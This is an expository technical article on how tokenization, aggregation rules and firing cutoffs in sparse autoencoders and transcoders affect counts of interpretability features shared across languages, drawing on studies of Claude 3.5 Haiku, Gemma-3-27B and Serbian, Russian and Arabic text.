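# How firing cutoffs, token counts and weak activations affect counts of features shared across languages

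## What is counted when features are called shared across languages

A large language model such as Claude or Gemma reads and writes dozens of languages with a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, want to know how far the model uses the same internal parts for every language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) gives a practical example, in which an auditor relies on one internal component to detect deception. If that component works mainly in English, less well in Russian and even less well in Serbian, the auditor could miss deceptive content in another language that would have been caught in English.

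The usual method is to give the model a text and its translation, list the internal features active on each, and measure how much the two lists overlap. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports many features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to one concept in several languages, and an overlap count quantifies that kind of finding. The count depends on several adjustable settings, some of which may affect a language differently depending on how much text in that language the model was trained on.

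### Tokens, activations and features

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or special characters. For instance, the French word *contraire* takes more than one token in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

At each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called its internal state, which each layer updates in turn. Attention layers also move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the state at the last token of a sentence can contain some information from every earlier token.

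Comparing these states neuron by neuron can mislead, because a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated functions. Two texts might therefore activate nearly the same neurons and still be unrelated. The common explanation, known as superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many neurons.

Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse dictionary, which rewrites the internal state as a few active features out of a very large stock. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder. For an internal state $x$, Templeton and colleagues compute the activation of feature $i$ as

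$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a direction that training finds, $b_i$ is an offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the state from the activations alone:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds back, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt state, and it also penalises the total amount of activation, which pushes most activations to exactly zero. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active at an average token. (This average is the dictionary's L0.) Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable property of the text. A famous example from their work fires most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

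*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder. It takes the internal state at one layer and approximates the output of the model's MLP blocks, which process each token position separately, at that layer and all later ones. About a hundred of its features are active per token.

Neither tool captures the whole model. The autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the internal state. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer test model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. An overlap count therefore covers only the features that a dictionary found, and it leaves out any concept the dictionary failed to isolate, even if the model uses that concept in several languages.

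Counts of shared features also depend on what "active" means. Under the ReLU formula, a feature is active if its activation is above zero, however weak. Many newer dictionaries have stricter rules built in, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes two such rules. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which training can set separately for each feature. TopK keeps only the *k* largest activations. A researcher can also apply another threshold afterwards. A feature's firing cutoff is the activation it must reach to count as active, whichever method is used.

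### Active sets and the Jaccard index

The features that pass the firing cutoff on a text form its active set. A feature may fire on some tokens and not others, so the researcher also needs an aggregation rule to decide whether it is active for the text as a whole. One rule counts any feature that fires anywhere in the text. Another counts only features that fire on the last token.

With two active sets $A$ and $B$ in hand, most studies compute the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union:

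$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. It ranges from 0, when the sets share no features, to 1, when they are identical.

Suppose that features 3, 8, 21, 40 and 77 are active on an English sentence, and features 8, 21, 40 and 95 on its French translation. Three features (8, 21 and 40) are in both sets and six are in at least one, so the index is 3/6, or 0.5. Every feature active on only one of the two sentences adds to the denominator, so the index may be lower than a reader expects when three of the four French features are also active in English.

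In the same toy case, raising the cutoff enough to exclude one weak activation can change the index substantially, even though the model does nothing different. If feature 95 is the one that fires only faintly on the French sentence, excluding it raises the index to 3/5, or 0.6. If it is feature 40 instead, the index falls to 2/6, or 0.33.

An index of 0.5 is also hard to interpret without knowing the index for unrelated texts. Two sentences on different subjects can still share features, such as those that track position in the text or the end of a sentence. Researchers therefore measure a random baseline, which is the overlap between unrelated texts in the same pair of languages. If unrelated English and French sentences had an index of 0.45, then 0.5 for a sentence and its translation would be weak evidence of shared meaning, but it would be strong evidence if the baseline were 0.05.

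### How little text makes a language "lower-resource"

Here, a lower-resource language is one with a small share of the model's training text. The field uses the term much more loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) closely examines 150 language-technology papers from 2017 to 2023 and finds little agreement on what the term means. Some papers based it on the number of speakers, others on a lack of basic software or trained linguists. The most common criterion was a lack of data, which most often meant labelled examples (cited in 39.8% of cases) rather than online text (6.9%). Share of training text is a narrow criterion, but it is the one that matters for features because a model first encounters a language through its training text.

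That share is hard to know exactly for any given model, so Karne uses the open web as a stand-in. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, publishes language statistics for the pages it collects. In the recent snapshots Karne cites, English is the main language of roughly 40–45% of pages. Russian is second with 6–7%, and Serbian has about 0.2–0.27%.

On these figures, the web has about six or seven pages in English for every one in Russian, and about 20 to 35 in Russian for every one in Serbian. Karne treats the difference as graded because there is no obvious cutoff. Serbian is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so there is even less text in each. A 2016 estimate puts usage at about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic.

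Serbian also has far more data than the languages with the least. The 2024 survey describes Warlpiri, an Australian language in the class with the least data, as having only some emerging content on the web. Serbian has a small share of a very large amount of text, so results about it may or may not carry over to languages with almost none.

### Anthropic's paragraphs in English, French and Chinese

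Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, approached the question of overlap through a small case of three prompts, in English, French and Chinese, that each call for the opposite of "small". The three prompts activated very similar chains of features. Of the 27 features that the team grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 still appeared for all three after the team pruned each chain to the features with real influence on the answer. Even for a single question, then, the number of shared features depends on whether a feature only has to be active or must also influence the answer.

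To see whether the pattern held more widely, the researchers collected paragraphs on diverse topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They ran each version through Claude 3.5 Haiku and used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features in total to record every feature that fired anywhere in the text. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they then computed intersection over union, which is the number of features that fired in both versions divided by the number that fired in at least one. As a baseline, they did the same calculation on unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

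Features near the start and end of the model were highly specific to one language, and those in the middle layers were much less so. This fits the idea that the first layers assemble tokens into concepts and the last ones turn concepts back into tokens of a particular language. The team also compared Haiku with a smaller model and found more sharing in Haiku. The increase was especially notable for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does.

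That factor of two comes from comparing dictionaries as well as models, so it should be read with some care. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders of up to 10 million features for their 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku. If the 18-layer model is the smaller one in the overlap comparison, as seems likely, the two counts may come from dictionaries of quite different sizes. This difference probably doesn't account for the result. When Karne used a dictionary 16 times as wide on another model, overlaps fell across the board, so a larger dictionary for Haiku would tend to hide an increase in sharing. But the tools differ enough that this result is only a hint.

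The design provides little direct evidence about lower-resource languages, since French and Chinese both have plenty of text. Its lasting contribution is its method, though Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later reported that the overlap grows with the length of the sample.

### Karne's 300 sentences in four written forms

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated text for testing translation systems, with about a hundred each from news, children's educational writing and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Serbian makes the study unusual because software can convert its Cyrillic text to Latin letter by letter with no loss, which changes the script but not the language, words or meaning.

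Every sentence also has a paraphrase and a random partner, which is an unrelated sentence in the same language and script whose length differs by at most three words. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Russian and Serbian, and native speakers checked and corrected the results. The 300 sentences, in four written forms and three conditions, make 3,600 texts.

The main model is Gemma-3-27B, which Google released openly along with a sparse autoencoder for each of its 62 layers. Each autoencoder is small, with 16,384 features, and uses JumpReLU. Karne looked only at the last token of each text and counted a feature as active if its activation was nonzero after the JumpReLU threshold. At layer 31, near the middle of the model, an average of 22.4 features were active per text.

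The table lists the mean Jaccard index over all layers for each comparison. The last column shows how many features two sets of 22 would have to share to reach that index.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean Jaccard index | Shared features in two sets of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | about 19 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 | about 17 |
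| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | about 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | about 12 |
| Meaning as well | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | about 5 |

The central result is the overlap of 0.39 between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The two have no script, language or wording in common, so the overlap above the 0.13 baseline presumably comes from their meaning. Karne concludes that the features encode meaning largely independently of surface form. The overlap dips in the first layer or two, rises to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle part of the network and then declines. Lindsey and colleagues had also found that the middle layers were least tied to one language, and because they used a different model, a different kind of dictionary and whole paragraphs instead of last tokens,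 the agreement is more persuasive than either result alone.

How high could the overlap have gone? A value of 1.0 is not a realistic ceiling, because rewording a sentence within English already brings the index down to 0.63. If one takes 0.63 as a rough upper mark and 0.13 as the floor, then 0.39 lies about halfway between them. (The upper mark comes from English alone, and Russian might have a different one.)

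The baselines also differ in kind. Only the English–Russian comparison has a strictly random baseline, which uses unrelated texts in the same two languages. For the script comparison, Karne sets Serbian Cyrillic against unrelated Russian sentences, which shows how much overlap a common script produces by itself. For the language comparison, the baseline is unrelated Serbian text in the other script, which isolates the effect of a common language. Both are sensible controls, but subtracting these baselines from 0.73 and 0.50 would not give the same kind of quantity as 0.39 minus 0.13.

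A larger gap for anyone interested in lower-resource languages is that none of the headline figures compares English with Serbian. The two that involve Serbian compare it with itself or with Russian, a close relative, and the meaning comparison uses English and Russian, the two languages with the most web text. The overlaps therefore show that shared features exist, but they don't rank languages by how much they share. Karne's evidence on that ranking comes from a separate test of how often individual features fail to fire on Serbian text.

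The absolute values are also specific to one model and one set of dictionaries. Karne repeated the work on Llama-3.1-8B with autoencoders from another group. The comparisons came out in the same order, but the script overlap was 0.48, compared with 0.73 on Gemma for the same sentences.

### The choices behind an overlap figure

Lindsey and colleagues and Karne ask nearly the same question, yet nobody could put their overlaps on one scale.

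| Choice | Lindsey and colleagues | Karne |
|---|---|---|
| Text unit | Paragraphs, with translations by Claude | Single sentences of about 20 words, with professional translations and checked paraphrases |
| Firing cutoff | JumpReLU in a cross-layer transcoder | JumpReLU in a sparse autoencoder, with a threshold for each feature |
| Aggregation rule | Active at any token of the text | Active at the last token |
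| Overlap index | Intersection over union, for each layer | Intersection over union, for each layer and as a mean over layers |

Who translated the text can also affect how many features appear to be shared. Native speakers corrected 29.3% of the machine-written Serbian paraphrases in Karne's data, compared with 9.3% of the Russian and 4.0% of the English ones. A study that used uncorrected machine translation for many languages could find less overlap in lower-resource languages simply because the translations were worse.

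The firing cutoffs in the table look alike partly because they share a name. JumpReLU is a type of rule, and its thresholds are set when each dictionary is trained, so they can differ between dictionaries. The aggregation rules differ more clearly. Under the "any token" rule, each additional token can add features to the active set but never remove them. The "last token" rule counts only features that fire on the final token, so a longer text doesn't give a feature more chances to be counted.

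Both studies use the Jaccard index, but not every study does. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) gives the percentage of each language's characteristic features that are also characteristic of English. That percentage rose from about 77% to 84% as the English share of the training data rose from 20% to 90%. These figures look far higher than Karne's 0.39, but they describe whole languages, while Karne compares pairs of sentences. They are also calculated by dividing the shared features by the features of one language, while the Jaccard index divides them by all the features found in either set. Two sets of equal size that share 77% of their members have a Jaccard index of only 0.63.

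## Unequal tokenization: the same sentence in different numbers of tokens

Tokenizers cut some languages into much smaller pieces than others. The 300 sentences in Karne's study average 26.3 tokens in English and 45.0 in Serbian Cyrillic, so the model processes about 70% more positions for the Serbian versions. That difference could change a count of active features even if the model handled the meaning identically in both languages.

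### Why some languages break into more pieces

A tokenizer's vocabulary comes from a sample of text. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. In English text, *t* and *h* often occur together, so *th* becomes a token early, and *the* soon after. If a language has little text in the sample, even its common words may be too rare to become tokens before the vocabulary is full, so the tokenizer splits them into shorter pieces.

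A language's script also affects how many tokens a sentence takes. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defragmenting Language Models* that Latin-script pieces dominate most vocabularies, and that standard tokenizers fall back on raw bytes for scripts they cover poorly. A Chinese character takes three bytes, compared with one for a Latin letter, so a token can be only part of a character.

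The same team counted tokens in 111 languages with the tokenizer of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Odia, a language of eastern India, needed about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content, despite a similar number of characters. Languages with less data generally needed more tokens, but script was the stronger predictor. Hindi has plenty of data and still needed over four times as many tokens as English, far more than many lower-resource languages in Latin script. The tokenizer also split Odia and Burmese, which Qwen3 officially supports, into more tokens than Māori and Amharic, which it doesn't.

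Fragmentation and scarce training text don't always go together, so researchers studying shared features can try to separate their effects. Hindi should show less overlap than a lower-resource language in Latin script if low overlap comes mainly from fragmentation, and more if it comes mainly from scarce text.

### Token counts under current tokenizers

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) traces the measurement of this inequality to two 2023 studies. Petrov and colleagues found that the same content could take up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia and colleagues studied 22 languages and linked the difference to price, since companies usually charge for their models by the token. Both studies predate the current generation of tokenizers.

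Somide's own measurements cover 20 African languages and eleven tokenizers, using professional translations of the same sentences. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5's tokenizer.

| Language and script | Tokens per word | Multiple of English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Hausa (Latin) | 1.64 | 1.35 |
| Swahili (Latin) | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Yoruba (Latin) | 2.26 | 1.85 |
| Bambara (Latin) | 2.41 | 1.98 |
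| Zulu (Latin) | 2.75 | 2.26 |
| Amharic (Ethiopic) | 8.97 | 7.36 |
| Bambara (N'Ko) | 10.86 | 8.92 |

Somide lists Bambara twice because it has two scripts, and the N'Ko version needs over four times as many tokens per word as the Latin one. Token counts can also change a great deal with a different tokenizer. Gemma 4 is a more recent relative of Karne's model, and with its tokenizer Amharic falls from 7.36 times the English figure to 2.47, while N'Ko barely changes, at 8.73. An overlap figure for Amharic on one model may therefore be a poor guide to Amharic on another.

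Token counts differ less among European languages. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) compares six tokenizers on parallel text and reports a range from about 1.2 tokens per word for English to about 3.1 for Greek and Maltese. In *Tokka-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss tokenizer uses 1.3 tokens per word for English, 1.5 for French and 1.7 for German. Czech and Polish range from 2.2 to 3.7 across the tokenizers in that comparison.

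On these figures, French is one of the easiest languages to compare with English, which matters when reading Anthropic's English–French overlaps. Claude's tokenizer might behave differently. Somide notes that Anthropic's public interface returns the number of tokens in a text but not where the text is split, so outsiders can measure how finely Claude divides a language but can't inspect the pieces.

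Tokens per word is also an imperfect unit, because languages differ in how much a word expresses. For Chinese and Thai, *Tokka-Bench* counts tokens per character instead. Gemma 3's figure of 0.37 for Thai means a token covers almost three characters, and it can't be meaningfully compared with the 1.3 tokens per word for English.

The multiples in the table have a milder version of the same problem. Somide divides one language's tokens per word by the English figure and treats the result as the extra tokens needed for the same meaning. This is exact only if both languages use the same number of words. In Karne's data, Serbian Cyrillic has 1.82 times as many tokens per word as English but only 1.71 times as many tokens in total, because the Serbian sentences have slightly fewer words. The gap is probably larger for a language like Zulu, which expresses more meaning in each word. For a feature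 count, the total number of tokens per sentence is more relevant because it is the number of positions at which a feature can fire.

*A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokenizer trained on text in about 200 languages. At the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's, it needs fewer tokens on English and on 161 of 204 languages in a standard test set. For the 25 languages of India in that set, the median reduction is about a quarter. Some of the gain probably comes from tokens that span several words. These also shorten English text, so lower counts across languages don't guarantee more equal ones. Training a language model with this tokenizer is still future work, and interpretability researchers will be working with older tokenizers for some time.

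### Where Serbian's extra tokens come from

We can use Karne's sentences to separate the effect of script from that of language. These are the averages for the original sentences under the Gemma-3-27B tokenizer.

| Written form | Words | Tokens | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.4 | 26.3 | 1.24 |
| Russian | 19.2 | 35.8 | 1.88 |
| Serbian Latin | 20.1 | 39.5 | 1.98 |
| Serbian Cyrillic | 20.1 | 45.0 | 2.26 |

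On average, a Serbian sentence in Cyrillic has 18.7 more tokens than its English counterpart. The same sentence in Latin script has 13.2 more, so most of the excess doesn't come from the alphabet. Russian supports this conclusion because it is written in Cyrillic but needs fewer tokens than Serbian in Latin script, probably because the tokenizer's training sample had enough Russian for it to learn longer Russian pieces.

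Karne argues against comparing texts with equal numbers of tokens, because the texts would then no longer have the same content. Cutting the Serbian Cyrillic sentences to the English length would remove about two-fifths of each one. Karne's random partners roughly match the originals in number of words and also come close in tokens (46.1 against 45.0 in Serbian Cyrillic). Fragmentation should therefore affect the random baseline about as much as the main comparison, which gives some protection against misreading the overlap.

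### What the extra tokens do to a feature count

When a sentence is split into more tokens, features have more positions at which to fire. If every token had 22.4 active features, the average for Karne's last tokens in layer 31, an English sentence would produce about 590 firings and its Serbian Cyrillic version about 1,010. Many of these would be the same features firing again, so the number of distinct features would grow more slowly than the number of firings, but under the "any token" rule it could still be higher for Serbian.

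Fragments may also activate features of their own. When a word is split into pieces, the model has to combine them, and any features involved would be on the list for the fragmented language but not necessarily on the English one. The overlap would then fall even if the two sentences led to the same concepts a few layers later.

Mehta and colleagues found evidence of such reassembly. For each layer, they took the model's internal state at one piece of a word, inserted it into a separate prompt designed to make the model repeat whatever the state represented, and checked whether the output began with the word. In one example, the tokenizer splits the name *Layla* into *L*, *ay* and *la*. *Lay* can be recovered at the second piece in the first layer, and the full name at the last piece in the fifth layer. They found similar step-by-step merging in languages from English to Gujarati. But their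 method tests what can be recovered from the whole internal state, so it doesn't show which entries of a sparse dictionary fire along the way, or how many.

Fragmentation can also increase overlap. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, note that over-splitting lower-resource languages artificially inflates the number of word pieces they share with other languages. Short pieces such as *ar* or *ad* appear in many languages that use the same alphabet. A feature that responds to one such piece can fire in two languages and count as shared, even if the words containing the piece are unrelated. This is most likely in the network's early layers, where many features respond to a single token.

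Shared tokens may also have effects deeper in the model. Kallini and colleagues trained 24 small models on six language pairs, each made up of English and one other language. They kept the way the text was split constant and varied which tokens the two languages shared. A token such as *pie*, which means "foot" in Spanish, could be either one shared vocabulary entry or two separate ones. In one condition, the languages shared only the tokens whose meanings differed most. For Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, those tokens then had more similar internal states across the two languages than tokens with the same meaning did. These states were measured in the middle of the network, where similarity would ideally reflect meaning.

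Common tokens also seem to help a model build connections between languages that it then uses, so it would be wrong to dismiss all the overlap they produce as an artefact. The same researchers trained their models on a reasoning task in English and tested them in the other language. In Spanish, the model with the normal set of shared tokens scored 74.6%, and the one with no shared tokens scored 42.7%.

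A third complication is that features for concepts may not fire until a word is complete. The model processes text from left to right, so at *ay* it can at best predict that *la* comes next. Suppose a feature for airports fires once in a sentence, at the end of the word for "airport", and the sentence has 26 tokens in English and 45 in Serbian Cyrillic. The count per sentence is the same in both languages, but the firing rate per token is over 40% lower in Serbian. The representation of the completed word may also form at a later layer, so a comparison at one early layer could miss a feature that both languages eventually use.

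Some of these effects raise the measured overlap and others lower it, so a high number of tokens per word is not enough to tell whether an overlap figure is too low or too high. The direction of the error also depends on the layer, the script and the aggregation rule.

### Arabic under a balanced tokenizer

Training the tokenizer equally on every language might remove the problem. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues tried this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (November 2025, revised February 2026). They trained small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The main models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters and were trained on web text, while a smaller set with 4 layers was trained on translated children's stories. The English share of the training data varied between models, but all of them used the same byte-pair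 tokenizer, which had about 120,000 entries and was trained on the same number of tokens from each language. The team also trained its cross-layer transcoders on equal samples from the five languages, so that the dictionaries wouldn't favour English.

Arabic still came out in more pieces, with 1.97 tokens per word against 1.53 for English. The pieces were also less useful. The tokenizer splits *reading* into *read* and *ing*, which are both meaningful units, but it splits the Arabic for "the radar" into *al-r*, *ad* and *ar*. By the team's count, 89% of Arabic tokens were fragments with no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of English ones. (The English figure is surprisingly high, so the contrast is probably more informative than either number.)

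Harrasse and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of Arabic, not to an unfair division of the vocabulary. As evidence, they give each language a ratio between 0.96 and 1.06, which they describe as tokens per word. That description can't be right, because they report 1.97 tokens per word for Arabic in the same appendix. The ratios may compare the shared tokenizer with single-language tokenizers, which would support the argument, but the definition is too brief to be sure.

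To see how fragmentation affects processing inside the model, the team traced which features influenced its answers to particular prompts. On Arabic prompts, the model used the layers up to layer 3, about a third of its 12 layers, to reassemble words. Arabic still reached the same kind of shared representation as the other languages in layers 5 and 6. If that holds more generally, extra features from reassembly should distort overlap mainly in early layers, and reporting only an average over layers would partly hide the distortion.

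The researchers also report that fragmented words have weaker links to the groups of features that matter for the answer. This finding is harder to interpret because they measured the link directly from the model's initial state for a token, before any layer had processed it. One would expect a meaningless fragment to have a weak link at that point, whether or not the model later recovers the word.

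After extra training on Arabic or German, the early layers became better at joining word pieces, as one would expect if reassembly had been a bottleneck. But after extra training on Chinese, fragmentation increased. The team used only one tokenizer, so it could not separate the effect of fragmentation from the effects of other differences between Arabic and English.

The study also shows how hard it is to compare languages fairly. To score how multilingual each feature was, the team recorded its activity over sequences of exactly 16 tokens. This gives every language the same number of positions, but at the rates above, 16 tokens hold about ten English words and only eight Arabic ones.

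### Karne's test of whether tokenization matters

Karne looked directly for an effect of tokenization by comparing Serbian sentences in Cyrillic and Latin script. For each of the 300 sentences, Karne subtracted the Latin token count from the Cyrillic token count. The difference ranged from −3 to 19, with a mean of 5.4 and a standard deviation of 3.6. If extra tokens reduce overlap, the sentences with the largest differences should have the lowest Jaccard index between the two scripts.

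Overlap fell slightly as the difference in token count grew. The correlation of −0.172 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003), but it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in overlap. The correlation between the token difference and the size of the active sets was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. Karne concludes that tokenization is not a meaningful cause of the differences between scripts.

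This is fairly convincing for the comparison that Karne made. However, a correlation only picks up differences between sentences. If Cyrillic fragmentation lowered the overlap of every sentence by the same amount, the correlation would be zero even if the effect were large. A rough check using Karne's figures suggests that the effect is small. If the relationship is a straight line, a sentence with no token difference would have an overlap only about a quarter of a standard deviation above the average.

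The result is much less informative about other ways of counting. Karne's active sets come from the last token alone, so extra tokens cannot directly enlarge them, and one would expect a correlation near zero between token count and set size. Most of the sentences presumably also end in a full stop, which looks the same in both scripts. By that token, the model has processed the rest of the sentence and could have reassembled the split words. A count over all tokens would also include features active on the fragments themselves.

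The test also averages overlap over all 62 layers. If reassembly mainly affects the first few layers, as the work on Arabic suggests, even a sizeable effect there would hardly change the average. Calculating the correlation separately for each layer would be more likely to reveal such an effect. Using the relative difference in token counts would also help, because longer sentences tend to have larger absolute differences and sentence length might affect overlap for other reasons.

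Both texts in each pair are Serbian and contain the same words. Cyrillic adds about 14% to the token count, whereas going from English to Serbian Cyrillic adds 71%, and the tokens then come from different words. The test provides little evidence about a gap that large, and researchers usually care about the gap between English and a lower-resource language.

A stronger test would change how a text is tokenized without changing its language or wording. Work by Mehta and colleagues suggests one way to do this. They add tokens for whole words and longer word pieces to an existing model, then adjust only the vectors that represent tokens, leaving the layers in between unchanged. A researcher could run the same Odia or Burmese sentences through the model before and after this change and compare each version's overlap with English. Any large change in overlap would be hard to attribute to the language,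 though the sparse dictionary might need checking because it was trained on the original model.

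## Firing cutoffs: how strongly a feature must fire to count

A firing cutoff can make a feature look specific to one language when the feature fires only a little less strongly in another. Suppose a feature scores 400 on an English sentence and 330 on its Serbian translation. The two languages share the feature at a cutoff of 300, but at 350 it counts as active only in English.

### The main types of cutoff

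The score, $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, is the quantity inside the ReLU formula given earlier, and the simplest cutoff is zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains why this cutoff lets in some false positives. A feature's score is high when the text has the property that the feature stands for. When the text lacks the property, the score is low but not always negative. Training could remove these false positives by lowering the offset $b_i$, but this would also reduce the feature's activation on texts that have the property.

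Their solution was JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own positive threshold $\theta_i$:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

During training, the threshold settles roughly where keeping a borderline activation improves the rebuilt state enough to offset the penalty for one more active feature. This balance is an average over the dictionary's training text, so a language with a small share of that text has little influence on the threshold.

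*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest scores at each token. TopK has no fixed threshold, so whether a feature is active depends on how strongly the other features fire at that token.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this rule. For a batch of $n$ tokens, their dictionary keeps the $n \times k$ largest scores across the batch, so some tokens can have more than $k$ active features and others fewer. In one of their dictionaries, the number of active features per token ranged from one to more than 80. The batch rule applies only in training. Afterwards, the dictionary uses a single threshold for all features, which Bussmann and colleagues estimate by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of many batches. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes,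 a text's active features no longer depend on the rest of the batch. This matters for overlap studies, because under the batch rule strong scores in an English sentence could push out features from a Serbian sentence in the same batch.

Researchers can also add their own cutoff. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), which compares features in different layers of a model, counts a feature as active if it reaches at least 20% of its highest activation over 17.5 million tokens. These maxima vary so widely that if every feature had the same cutoff, one might never reach it while another almost always exceeded it.

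Constant cutoffs also transfer badly between models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a minimum activation of 0.1 for Pythia-160M and 100 for Apertus-8B because the two models' activations are on such different scales. A compromise is to set one cutoff per dictionary, based on its own activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses the median of all positive activations, which adjusts for the scale of the dictionary but not for differences between features. Half of all positive activations fall below this cutoff, and a language with weaker activations than the others would lose more than half of its own.

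The table shows how each type of cutoff responds if every activation in a language is weaker by the same factor.

| Cutoff | A feature is active if | Active features per token | Effect of uniform weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $z_i > 0$ | Varies | None |
| JumpReLU | $z_i > \theta_i$ | Varies | Removes features near their own thresholds |
| TopK | $z_i$ is among the $k$ largest | $k$ | None |
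| BatchTopK, after training | $z_i > \theta$ | Varies | Removes the weakest features |
| Share of maximum | $f_i \geq 0.2\,M_i$ | Varies | Removes features near 20% of their maximum $M_i$ |

Weaker activations don't change which features count under the ReLU rule, because a positive number stays positive when it shrinks, but the rule also produces the false positives. A share-of-maximum cutoff would also be unaffected if researchers measured each feature's maximum separately in each language, because the maximum would shrink along with the other activations. That would take a lot of text in every language, since the highest activation in a small sample is likely to fall well short of the true maximum.

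### How weaker firing becomes absence

Suppose that a feature has activation $a_i$ on an English text and threshold $\theta_i$, and that activations on the translation are $s$ times as strong, where $s$ is below 1. The feature stays active if $s\,a_i \geq \theta_i$, or equivalently if

$$\frac{a_i}{\theta_i} \geq \frac{1}{s}$$

The ratio on the left is the feature's margin. If activations are 20% weaker, $s$ is 0.8 and a feature needs an English margin of at least 1.25 to still count as firing.

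Karne reports how far active features exceeded their firing thresholds in layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, where an average of 22.4 features were active per text. The median active feature fired at 1.67 times its threshold, and 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds. These two figures are enough to calculate the share of active features lost at two levels of weakening.

| Uniform weakening | Margin needed | Features lost out of 22.4 | Jaccard index if it was 1.00 | Jaccard index if it was 0.39 |
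|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 9% | 1.10 | 2.6 (11.6%) | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 11.2 (half) | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The fourth column describes a translation that would activate exactly the same features as the English text if it activated them as strongly. The last column starts from Karne's English–Russian overlap and assumes that shared features have the same margins as the rest. With a 40% weakening, that overlap would fall by about two-fifths even if the model lost no concepts. Subtracting the random baseline wouldn't undo the effect, because the baseline would fall only from 0.13 to about 0.08, and the gap between the two would shrink from 0.26 to 0.15.

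A weakening of 20%, about the size that *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports for medium- to low-resource languages, would remove roughly a quarter of the active features. (This is an interpolation, on the assumption that margins become steadily less common as they get larger.)

Karne gives the same figures as evidence that the cutoff selects "genuinely engaged features rather than threshold noise". This is a persuasive answer to the worry about noise. The lowest threshold at this layer is 201, so no active feature fires at close to zero, and a random change of a few percent would remove only a small part of the active set. But a language that weakens every feature moves the whole set towards the thresholds at once. A feature that fires at 1.5 times its threshold is clearly engaged, yet a 40% weakening would still remove it from the active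 set.

Karne's margins also come from all four written forms in the dataset, not just English. They cover 80,578 feature-text pairs, which at 22.4 features per text accounts for all 3,600 texts. If features fire more strongly in English than in Serbian, the margins for English alone would be larger and the losses in the table somewhat smaller. Layer 31 may also not be typical of the other 61 layers.

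The figures include only active features, so they don't show how many narrowly failed to fire. To find out, a researcher could take the features that are active in English but missing in Serbian and check their Serbian scores before the cutoff. A score of 320 against a threshold of 339 would mean that the feature responded weakly but fell just short of the cutoff, while a score near zero would mean that it hardly responded at all. A cruder test would be to lower the Serbian thresholds by a fifth and count again. This would admit some false positives, so the random baseline would need the same adjustment.

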